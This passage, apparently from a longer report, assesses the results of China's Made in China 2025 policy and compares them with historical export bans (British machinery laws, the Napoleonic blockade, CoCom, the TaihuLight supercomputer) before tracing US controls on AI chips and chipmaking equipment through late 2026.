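The chip industry received the largest fund, the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"), which has raised about 683 billion yuan ($94 billion) since 2014, including $47.5 billion in a third round in May 2024. State-led investment in chips from all levels of government had exceeded $150 billion by 2024, roughly three times what the United States earmarked for chip production in its CHIPS and Science Act.

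### Why the name vanished

The market-share targets alarmed foreign governments, which saw them as an attempt to decide in advance who would win. In March 2018, a US government investigation found that Chinese trade practices, including Made in China 2025, were "unreasonable and discriminatory". Washington then imposed tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods, citing the plan's industries.

Chinese officials stopped using the name "Made in China 2025". In 2017 the industry ministry invited companies to apply for "Industrial Transformation and Upgrading (Made in China 2025)" funding, and in 2018 it issued the same invitation without the words in brackets. The government also removed many documents about the plan from its websites, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Most targets of 'Made in China 2025' plan achieved*.

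The policy continued under names such as "dual circulation" and "high-quality growth", but its purpose shifted. Mischer argues that American restrictions on the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE turned a plan for growth into a drive for self-reliance. In a 2020 speech, Xi Jinping called for a domestic production system that could keep the economy going in extreme circumstances.

### Targets and results

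The table compares some of the targets with the results Blaugher and colleagues reported in November 2025. Percentages are Chinese firms' share of the Chinese market unless otherwise noted.

| Product | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electric and plug-in vehicles, number sold | 3 million | 3.5 million in 2021 |
| Electric and plug-in vehicles, share | 80% | About 91% in 2024 |
| Chips | 50% by 2020 | 16.6% in 2020 |
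| Chipmaking equipment | 50% by 2020 | 16% in late 2024 |
| Computer-controlled machine tools | 80% by 2025 | About 33% |
| Industrial robots | 70% by 2025 | 52% in 2024 |
| 150-seat airliner (C919) | Deliveries by 2020 | In service from 2023 |
| Large airliners | 10% by 2025 | 7% in 2024 |
| CJ-1000A airliner engine | On the market by 2025 | Still in trials |
| High-speed trains | 350 km/h | Met |
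| Trains, share of sales made abroad | 40% by 2025 | 16% in 2020–2023 |
| New drugs with foreign approval | 5–10 by 2025 | 7 in the US since 2019 |
| Advanced medical devices in hospitals | 70% by 2025 | 26% for imaging, 52% for life support |

China made large gains in some industries where it missed its targets. Chinese robot makers almost tripled their share of the home market from 18 percent in 2015 but still fell short. China's share of world production capacity for the older types of chips used in cars and household goods rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023. Other targets could be easy to meet. The Green Book's target was for Chinese firms to supply over 80 percent of the home market for renewable and nuclear generating equipment by 2025, but in wind turbines they already had over 95 percent in 2015.

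Estimates of the results also differ by source. Mischer puts the robot makers' share in 2024 at 48 percent instead of 52. For chips, Blaugher and colleagues expected Chinese suppliers to meet about 30 percent of home demand by the end of 2025, while *From assembly line to advanced manufacturing* (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2026) estimated about 20 percent.

### Electric cars and airliners

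China began promoting electric vehicles around 2007, hoping to leapfrog the foreign companies that dominated petrol cars. Manufacturers received grants, cheap loans and discounted land and electricity. Buyers received rebates, tax exemptions and faster registration, and local governments bought electric buses and taxis and subsidised chargers. From 2015 to 2019, a car qualified for central government subsidies only if its battery was Chinese, so Chinese battery makers had a protected market just as demand was growing quickly. One of them, CATL, had nearly 38 percent of the world market in 2024.

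The carmaker BYD sold 69,222 electric and plug-in vehicles in 2015 and almost 4.3 million in 2024, doubling its annual sales about six times in nine years. Foreign investment helped too. After Tesla opened a factory in Shanghai in 2019, its suppliers had to raise their standards, and Chinese carmakers could soon buy the better parts as well.

Chinese brands had 62 percent of world electric vehicle sales in 2024, but this figure depends heavily on the home market. China accounted for 11 million of the 17 million vehicles sold worldwide. Chinese brands had roughly 9 percent of the other six million, or about 562,000 vehicles. Exports have since grown quickly, and BYD alone delivered nearly a million vehicles abroad in 2025. But most Chinese makers of electric cars and batteries lose money, because state support created far more capacity than the market needs.

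The C919 airliner also had state money and a guaranteed home market. COMAC, its state-owned maker, promised a first flight in 2016 and deliveries in 2019. The aircraft first flew in 2017 and entered service in 2023, and COMAC delivered only 13 in 2024. The aircraft has a shorter range than comparable models and burns more fuel. Chinese state media reported 1,061 orders by September 2023, but only Chinese-owned airlines have confirmed any. European regulators began assessing the aircraft in 2021 and do not expect to certify it before 2028.

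Foreign companies still supply the C919's engines and many key components. The Chinese CJ-1000A should eventually replace the foreign engine, but by November 2025 it had not been tested on a C919. Only three companies make engines for commercial jets, although many countries, including China, make good military ones. Airlines need engines that burn little fuel and rarely need repair, and a new maker has no record of either.

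State airlines can keep COMAC in business while it learns. Since its smaller C909 entered service, Chinese airlines have bought no foreign regional jets, and the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer has closed its factory in Harbin. But captive customers also give COMAC less reason to match its foreign rivals, whereas Korean chipmakers had to win customers in Texas.

### Why the verdicts differ

In April 2024 the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper owned by the Chinese internet company Alibaba, reported that China had met 86 percent of more than 260 goals, which the newspaper had compiled from official books and other sources. Each goal counted equally, and many seem to have required only a first working copy. For example, the newspaper judged that China had met most of its goals in chips because Chinese companies could make desktop processors and solid-state drives. The newspaper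 also concluded that American sanctions had proved ineffective, but its count does not show how many goals China would have met without them.

Blaugher and colleagues, writing for the congressional commission, mostly looked at who supplies the market. They put chips among the failures and found that China had broadly met its goals in half of the sectors. That total depends on how they grouped the industries. They counted space equipment separately as a success, although the plan put it in the same sector as aircraft, and China missed every aircraft target they list. They also counted medicine as a success because of China's progress in drugs, although China missed two of the three targets for medical devices.

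Boullenois and colleagues at the research firm Rhodium Group assessed Made in China 2025 for the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members both sell to China and compete with Chinese firms. They asked whether China had reduced its imports, reduced its reliance on foreign companies, become competitive abroad, and taken the lead in technology. The first two can differ because a foreign firm that moves its factory to China cuts Chinese imports but keeps control of the technology. The researchers found that imports had fallen in most areas and that Chinese firms had gained market share in every targeted sector but still trailed foreign firms at the cutting edge in most of them.

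The European Chamber, which represents European companies in China, rated each sector on a dial from dependence to technological leadership, using desk research, its members' views and a business survey. Readers disagree about which sectors the dials show China leading. The University of Jena lists ships, railways and electric vehicles, while Blaugher and colleagues list electrical equipment instead of railways.

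The verdict on railways depends on the measure used. Boullenois and colleagues rated high-speed rail as strong on all four of their questions, and Mischer notes that China's state-owned train maker had half the world market in 2022. Blaugher and colleagues marked the sector as a shortfall because only 16 percent of sales were abroad. But China built almost all of the world's new high-speed lines in these years, so its train makers sold mostly at home, and this measure counts that domestic boom as a failure.

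The disagreement probably comes more from the different measures used than from the sponsors' interests. The Hong Kong newspaper and the American commission's staff agree that electric vehicles and power equipment did very well and that progress in new materials was poor. An article from the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business also calls the plan largely a success, and a person interviewed for it estimates that 60 to 70 percent of the targets were met.

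### How much the plan caused

A scorecard cannot show what Chinese industry would have achieved without the plan. Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, tried to find out by comparing companies. The government never published a list of the firms it supported. Listed companies have to disclose their subsidies, but only 109 of the 285,977 records up to 2018 mention the plan. Branstetter and Li therefore searched companies' annual reports for its name and treated a firm as supported from the year it first mentioned the plan. A manual check showed that these firms expected to benefit. Their sample had 1,657 manufacturers, 718 of them supported, and covered 2011 to 2018. They estimated this equation:

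outcome = β × supported + controls + firm effect + year effect

The firm and year effects serve the same purpose as the industry and year effects in the study of the Stasi's spying. The coefficient β measures how much more a firm's results changed after it gained support than other firms' results did over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups' results would have moved in parallel without the support.

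Supported firms received about 20 percent more in innovation subsidies, and their research and development spending rose by about 0.45 percentage points as a share of sales, compared with a sample average of 3.9 percent. Branstetter and Li found no clear effect on total subsidies, patents, labour productivity, total factor productivity or profit margins. Given the margin of error, total factor productivity could have risen by up to about 5 percent, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. Extending the data to 2021 gave much the same results.

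The supported firms were already larger than other firms before 2015 and spent more on research, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Has “Made in China 2025” Caused China’s Manufacturing Firms to Be More*, a summary of the version published in 2024. They received no more in total subsidies than other firms, so the plan may mainly have moved subsidies from one purpose to another.

This is good evidence about the plan but weaker evidence about Chinese industrial policy as a whole. The comparison firms also received subsidies, and a measure that helped a whole industry, such as the battery rule, would have helped firms that never mentioned the plan. Branstetter and Li partly addressed this by treating every firm in the targeted industries as supported, with broadly similar results. But their data leave out unlisted companies, and the patent results are unreliable because officials favoured firms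 that already had many patents.

Two other studies also give mixed results. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Industrial Policy Meets Comparative Advantage*, studied smaller technology firms. Before the plan, firms whose mix of capital and labour suited their region applied for more patents than other firms. In the targeted industries, this advantage disappeared in 2015 and 2016, when bank lending to those industries rose, but the effect then faded. *The Power and Pitfalls of Industrial Policy* found that the 2010 program raised patent counts and output in the targeted industries but did much less for innovation quality or employment.

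Much of China's rise also came before the plan. Chinese companies already had about 85 percent of the home market for high-speed trains in 2009, and China made 40 percent of the world's solar cells in 2008. Its share of world manufacturing rose from 14 percent in 2008 to 26 percent in 2015, but had reached only 28.8 percent by 2023. A larger share is harder to increase, so the slowdown does not prove that the plan failed, but there is no sign in these totals that the plan sped up China's rise.

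Boullenois and colleagues describe the effort as wasteful. Local governments backed duplicate projects in the same industries, and total factor productivity growth stagnated over the decade. They still credit the plan with a surge in industrial capability. Both could be true, since a country can become very good at making batteries while wasting money on battery factories. But their report has no comparison group, so its evidence that the plan caused the surge is weaker than its evidence of waste. Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, write that the systematic study of China's industrial policy is still in its infancy.

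### Where catching up was quick

Chinese firms gained ground fastest in industries where production could grow quickly, the home market was large, or the technology was too new to have an established leader. Electric cars had all three advantages. Ships and solar panels had fast-growing production and a large home market, and the state could provide both by paying for capacity and creating demand.

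Progress was slowest where a few foreign companies held know-how that they did not need to share. Chinese firms have over 99 percent of their home market for simple machine tools. But Japan's Fanuc and Mitsubishi and Germany's Siemens supply 69 percent of the Chinese market as a whole, and foreign firms make 90 percent of the high-end ball screws, the parts that move a tool precisely into position. Local governments also moved their subsidies from machine tools to robots, and some machine-tool makers went bankrupt.

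Bargaining power explains part of the difference between trains and chips. Foreign train makers needed access to the Chinese market, so Beijing could demand their technology in return. But Chinese exporters needed foreign chips for the phones and computers they assembled, so Beijing was unwilling to block those chips to force their makers to share technology. In farm machinery, buyers kept choosing foreign high-end tractors despite subsidies for Chinese ones, because the foreign machines were more reliable and easier to get repaired. But Chinese cotton-picking machines took over their home market after American restrictions on trade with Xinjiang, the main cotton region, made foreign machines harder to get.

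This pattern is only a rough guide, because analysts inferred it afterwards from about a dozen industries in which several of these features occurred together. New medicines are an exception. They depend on research and have powerful incumbents, but China met its targets there, helped by a faster approval process and scientists who returned from abroad. The Green Book set only vague goals for drones, yet the Chinese company DJI, already the leading drone maker in 2015, has almost 70 percent of the world market.

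AI was not one of the ten sectors, but it includes both kinds of industry. AI models are a new technology with a huge Chinese market, whereas the machines that make advanced chips come from a few companies with decades of know-how. If the pattern holds, Chinese firms should catch up sooner in models than in chips.

### The plans that followed

Chinese leaders seem to regard the approach as a success. In 2023 the government published a new Green Book that added established industries such as textiles and household appliances, and Xi began to promote "new productive forces", a broader version of the same idea. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026) calls the result "an industrial policy of everything".

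The five-year plan of March 2026 added intelligent driving, robots with AI, nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces. It also promises "extraordinary measures" in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. China missed its earlier targets or made little progress in several of these areas. Where Chinese firms already lead, the plan targets the next generation of technology, such as new types of batteries and solar cells. Support rarely ends when a company has caught up. For example, China's state-owned train maker was still the seventh-largest recipient of direct subsidies among listed companies.

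Beijing is changing its industrial policy tools because money is tighter. It is merging guidance funds under closer central control and cutting wasteful local subsidies. It also relies more on government agencies and state-owned companies to buy new technologies, including AI, before there is much of a private market. Boullenois and colleagues warn in their 2026 report that supporting so many industries at once could weaken the effect on each, and point to falling profits and slower growth in research spending in key sectors. Mischer reports that at least a fifth of industrial companies were losing money by 2025. He thinks Beijing accepts this because it hopes a few companies will eventually make a breakthrough if enough of them compete in strategic technologies.

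## Export bans and embargoes before the AI era

American restrictions helped turn Made in China 2025 into a drive for self-reliance. For centuries, leading countries have refused to sell technology to their rivals. They reason that a country that cannot buy a machine must do without it, use a worse one or work out how to build it. Each of these delays the rival, and the leader hopes to develop something better in the meantime.

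An export ban can fail through leakage, when the follower smuggles the machine in, buys it from a third country or hires people who know how to make it. It can also fail through substitution, because removing the leader's product from the follower's home market gives local producers customers they could not have won otherwise. Stricter enforcement shelters those producers more, so it can make substitution more likely.

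### Britain's ban on machines and artisans

In the early eighteenth century, Britain forbade craftsmen to emigrate to rival countries. Later acts, many of them passed between 1774 and 1786, banned the export of textile machinery and of equipment for making metal goods, glass, paper and pottery. Parliament allowed artisans to emigrate from 1824 and ended the ban on machinery exports in 1843.

Samuel Slater had served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines. He sailed to America in 1789 with the design in his head and no drawings for customs officers to find. By the end of 1790 he had machines of Arkwright's type running in Pawtucket, Rhode Island. These were the first working American copies, about 19 years after Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill in 1771. Other emigrants lied under oath. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977)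 cites a letter from Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools and amused the American customs officers by explaining that an oath taken for convenience did not count.

Smuggling machines was not much harder. According to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a commentary on Jeremy's article, smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. Jeremy concluded that the policy grew more contradictory and less enforceable over time. After 1824, for example, a mechanic could legally go abroad and build a machine he could not legally take with him. Many manufacturers also opposed the ban because it lost them customers and, as Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* notes, encouraged other countries to develop their own machines.

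France acquired the machines but was slow to use them widely. Its government paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders, and a mill owner in Toulouse recruited 12 engineers from Britain, four of whom later moved to other French firms. Yet in 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies and Britain about 18,000. Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, argues that the French could get blueprints and some expert help, but not the practical skill that large numbers of British machines and workers would have brought. French spinners themselves blamed cheap British yarn.

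The ban therefore probably delayed volume production more than it delayed the first machines. The delay is hard to measure in years because British competition held French mills back at the same time. For Philadelphia, Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* attributes the timing to market forces and technical constraints as well as to efforts to help or hinder the transfer.

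### What a blockade did for French cotton

The Napoleonic Wars removed much of the British competition. From 1806 Napoleon tried to keep British goods out of Europe. This was an import ban by the country trying to catch up, but it affected French spinners much as a British refusal to sell yarn would have. It affected some regions far more than others, which allowed Juhász to measure the effect.

The French army and customs officers guarded the northern coast fairly well, but Britain controlled Gibraltar and Malta, and Spain rose against the French in 1808. Traders therefore smuggled British goods in through southern Europe. For northern France this was a huge detour, while the south saw much less change. Juhász used shipping records to reconstruct the routes and calculated each region's effective distance from London, counting a kilometre at sea as 0.15 kilometres on land. The average rose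 from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. She then estimated this equation for 88 departments, the administrative regions of the French Empire, in 1803 and 1812:

spindles = γ × ln(distance to London) + department effect + year effect

The study measured spinning capacity as the number of spindles, the parts of a spinning machine that twist the thread, per thousand inhabitants. The estimate of γ was 33.11, so a department whose effective distance doubled gained about 23 spindles per thousand people. The difference in effect between a lightly affected department (the 25th percentile) and a heavily affected one (the 75th) was about equal to the average department's capacity in 1812. The empire's total rose from 380,000 spindles to about 1.4 million.

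Juhász found no similar effect in wool or leather, which Britain and France traded less, so it is less likely that other wartime changes favouring the north explain the result. Government favour is also an unlikely explanation, because Napoleon disliked depending on imported raw cotton and in 1810 offered a million francs for a machine to spin flax.

The gains outlasted the war. Each additional spindle a department had in 1812 because of the blockade was associated with two or three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. Departments that gained more spindles from the blockade also had higher industrial output per head in 1860, but not at the later dates Juhász checked. The published version, *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018), reports the same pattern.

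Because the study compares regions within France, it cannot show how much France gained as a whole. Some southern mills went bankrupt while northern ones grew, and tariffs continued to protect French spinners after 1815. Exports are better evidence of a national gain. France was a net importer of cotton goods before the wars and a net exporter by the end of the blockade, and cotton goods made up 7.5 percent of its exports in 1828. But France also had an established cotton industry and British-trained mechanics. Juhász warns that protection can be a very blunt tool where such conditions are missing, and she told the American Economic Association (2017) that the infant-industry argument really only works for countries behind the frontier.

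### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, ran the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. It began work in January 1950 with seven members, including the United States, Britain and France, and eventually had 17. The embargo also covered China, under stricter rules until 1957.

According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy, and industrial goods with possible military uses, such as computers and jet engines. For goods on the industrial list, members agreed not to sell the most sensitive items at all, to sell others only up to a set quantity, and to sell the rest freely as long as they monitored the use and reported the sale. Firms could request exceptions to sell banned items. Officials considered these requests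 every week in Paris, and every member had to agree.

The embargo lists grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958. From the mid-1960s the number stayed around 150, but the value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States had the strictest controls but accounted for about half of the exceptions, because American firms led in computers and were often the only possible supplier.

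CoCom had no treaty and could not enforce its decisions. At first the United States could pressure its allies because they depended on its aid, which in 1949 was worth more than three times Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 that trade was larger than the aid. Sweden and Switzerland never joined, and both could supply some of the goods on CoCom's list.

The best-known breach of CoCom's export controls involved Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, and Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how a Soviet trade organisation linked to the KGB bought four Japanese milling machines in 1981 for $17.4 million. Each could cut ship propellers along nine axes at once. CoCom banned machine tools with three or more axes, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese authorities that it was selling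 a simpler model to a civilian plant. Kongsberg supplied the computer controls and labelled them spare parts. All four machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, where they could be used to make smoother propellers for quieter submarines. Four more machines followed in 1983, disguised as drilling machines.

Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and executives of both the subsidiary and its parent resigned. The Pentagon said that undoing the damage would cost at least $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, while other estimates went as high as $100 billion. This range suggests that nobody knew the cost, but the case shows how much a few machines can matter if they make other equipment. The US National Academies' 1987 report *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* calls such machines "keystone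 equipment". Its expert panel thought that losing a few units of most other products would have little military significance.

Documents from a KGB officer who spied for France showed that Soviet agencies met more than 3,500 requests for Western hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980, and that about 70 percent of the items they obtained were under export controls.

### How long CoCom delayed the Soviets

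The National Academies panel judged that the Soviet Union was five to ten years behind the West in most technologies with both civilian and military uses, and was not closing the gap. It is unknown how much of this lag the embargo caused. In *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a RAND Corporation study, Gustafson (1981) argued that Soviet industry's internal obstacles held back innovation far more than even the strictest embargo could. The archives partly support him, since they show that Soviet organisations often bid against each other for the same Western computer. Galeev and Sastry report in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that a truck factory, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all tried to get one IBM machine.

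*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Hoover Institution review of historical research that found no "substantial evidence" that the embargo significantly affected Soviet technology. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because nobody can observe how Soviet technology would have developed without the embargo. In 1985 the CIA expected that complete factories or detailed know-how from the West or Japan would narrow particular Soviet gaps in computing, at least for a while. If so, withholding them probably kept those gaps open. However, the Japanese memory plant in Yerevan produced very little after the Soviet Union bought it.

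On the evidence, the CoCom embargo probably delayed the Soviet Union where its engineers could have made good use of Western equipment, mostly in military industry, and achieved much less in the civilian industries that struggled to absorb even the equipment they bought legally. Galeev and Sastry make the broader claim that CoCom worked for all practical purposes, though they also call its results mixed.

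### The supercomputer that China built anyway

In February 2015 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's National University of Defense Technology and three supercomputing centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) cited the university's use of American processors in two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, that officials believed were involved in nuclear weapons work. The department also blocked Intel from supplying new Xeon Phi processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world.

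In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place. It ran at 93 petaflops, or 93 quadrillion calculations a second, on Linpack, the standard test for ranking supercomputers. This was nearly three times Tianhe-2's speed. All its processors were Chinese, and each was roughly as fast as Intel's newest Xeon Phi.

The dates do not support the common view that TaihuLight proved the ban had backfired. The organisation that built TaihuLight had already built a supercomputer with an earlier chip of the same family in 2011, and Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, concluded that the ban probably had no effect on TaihuLight's schedule. He thought it had delayed the upgrade of its target, Tianhe-2, which could otherwise have reached about 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight appeared. Feldman also believed the ban had led China to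 make a more concerted effort to produce its own processors. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who helps compile the ranking, agreed in an interview with SC16 (2016), a supercomputing conference, that China had invested heavily after the ban.

TaihuLight showed that Chinese engineers could design a competitive processor and make more than 40,000 of them work together. Two scientific programs reached 30 to 40 petaflops on it, so it was useful for more than a benchmark. But its memory was slow. On a test that moves a lot of data, it reached 0.371 petaflops, or 0.3 percent of its theoretical peak. Tianhe-2, an older machine with Intel chips, was faster at this kind of work, reaching 1.1 percent of its peak, or about 0.6 petaflops.

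The developers did not disclose the manufacturing process for the chips, so TaihuLight was no evidence that Chinese factories had reached the frontier in chipmaking. A state laboratory that needs only 40,000 chips can also ignore costs, while a commercial chipmaker has to sell millions at a competitive price.

An American machine overtook TaihuLight in June 2018. TaihuLight still ranked 24th in the world in November 2025, without any upgrade, according to Lafayette's *National Supercomputing Centre and Sunway TaihuLight*. The United States meanwhile kept adding organisations to its Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) named the same defence university, first listed four years earlier, as one of three organisations leading China's work on exascale computers, which are about ten times as fast as TaihuLight.

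### When denial buys time

Denying other countries a technology or material has worked best when it has few suppliers. The spinning jenny had many potential suppliers, because it cost only about seven times a spinner's weekly wage and a good mechanic could build one. The National Academies panel thought a complete embargo was possible only for very expensive items that exist in small numbers, such as supercomputers. New suppliers can also emerge. The American uranium monopoly lost its value once Soviet prospectors found more ore, and China no longer needed American processors for its fastest supercomputer once the Sunway chip was ready.

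How easily people can carry know-how abroad also matters. One apprentice could take cotton spinning to America because a single person could understand the whole machine. In computing, the Soviet Union rarely managed to recruit American engineers. Galeev and Sastry see this as an important difference from China, which has hired specialists from TSMC and from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines.

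Export bans also need allies' agreement when those allies can supply the same goods. In 1979 the United States sold the Soviet Union $183 million of high-technology goods, about a tenth of what West Germany, France and Japan sold it together, so an American ban alone would have achieved little. CoCom worked better because its members mostly kept to the same lists, though only the United States controlled what buyers did with its goods after the first sale. The 2015 refusal did not need allies because Intel is an American company, but the controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines since 2022 do, because some of the most important suppliers are Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese.

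Gustafson thought export controls were most justified where Soviet engineers were already skilled, because they could learn the most from a foreign machine. But skilled engineers are also the most likely to build a substitute, as the Sunway designers did. A ban should therefore delay a country most when it can use a product well but is still far from being able to make it.

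## Controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. A ban looked promising because Chinese engineers could already train good AI models, but Chinese factories were years from making the chips those engineers used. The whole world also depends on one to three companies for some steps in making an AI chip.

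### Five steps and their suppliers

Nvidia, the American company that sells most of the world's AI chips, owns no chip factory. Its engineers design the circuits with specialised software, which comes mainly from Cadence and Synopsys in the United States and from a unit of Siemens. Controls are least effective at the design step, since Huawei and several smaller Chinese firms design their own AI chips.

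Controls restrict access most strongly in lithography, the step in which a machine prints circuit patterns on a silicon wafer with light. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells EUV machines, while ASML and Nikon of Japan make the best DUV machines. A factory without EUV can still print very fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error, which lowers the share of chips that work.

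Making a chip takes hundreds of steps that alternate printing patterns with etching and coating. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply most of the machines other than those that print the patterns. TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI processors, and only Samsung and Intel are close to TSMC in manufacturing technology.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits next to the processor and supplies it with data. Without enough of it, the processor is idle much of the time. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. The last step, packaging, joins the processor and memory on one base with very fine wiring. TSMC does most of the packaging for Nvidia, but China has large packaging companies and the tolerances are looser than in lithography, so a ban at this step would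 achieve less.

### The rules on chips

The first rules, of October 7, 2022, required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both how fast it calculated and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, would normally refuse the licence. The rules also restricted equipment for China's most advanced chip factories and barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence. Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for training AI, exceeded both limits. Nvidia soon offered China the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast but exchanged data more slowly.

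In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by dropping the limit on data exchange. It also added the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List. Foundries then needed a licence to make chips for them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. From November 2023 exporters also needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to a subsidiary in another country. Nvidia responded with the H20, which calculated far more slowly but had fast memory, so it was better suited to running models than to training them.

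In its last weeks, the Biden administration issued another set of rules, summarised in Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). In December 2024 it cut off exports to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more types of chipmaking equipment. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 required authorisation to export advanced chips almost anywhere. About 18 close allies were exempt from most of the limits, while most other countries faced quotas. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that countries and companies that accepted security conditions could still get large clusters of chips.

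The diffusion rule never took full effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and stop enforcing it in the meantime. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS promised to issue a replacement later. The same day, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export controls.

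Policy on sales to China then changed several times. Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). But Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200, one generation behind its Blackwell chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into force on January 15, 2026, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, including proof of sufficient supply in the United States, testing by an American third party and safeguards against remote use by others. The chips also had to pass through the United States, where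 the government collected a 25 percent tariff.

Few H200s reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that he told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal". Beijing was refusing most deliveries. In August it let in the first chips, for ByteDance and Tencent, under Chinese import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, says the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips but required most of them to stay outside mainland China.

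Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips.

Meanwhile, Washington was restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips outside China. When BIS suspended the diffusion rule in 2025, some exporters evidently concluded that they could sell to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. On May 31, 2026, BIS clarified that its 2023 licence requirement had applied to such sales all along, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Chinese companies could still rent time on chips in foreign data centres, such as those in Malaysia.

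In mid-November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule against such rentals, effective immediately. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and other embargoed countries must now identify the end users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Exporters also need new licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies with pending sales have 90 days to get the licences (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Qualifying companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their activities (EconoTimes, *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide*, 2026).

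In early December 2026, the United States bans sales of the best American chips to China, the H200 is legal with a licence but Nvidia is not shipping it, and a rule only weeks old restricts rental abroad. Congress may make much of this harder to reverse. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence act, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three of them. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines.

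### The rules on machines

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. In July 2023 Japan began requiring licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and that September the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced DUV machines. The Dutch extended the requirement to two older models in 2024.

Chinese factories bought many chipmaking machines before the rules took effect. China accounted for 14 percent of ASML's machine sales in 2022 and 41 percent in 2024. It made up nearly a third of the company's revenue in 2025, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026), and ASML expects about 20 percent in 2026. So for roughly two years, the announced controls probably increased the number of machines China owned.

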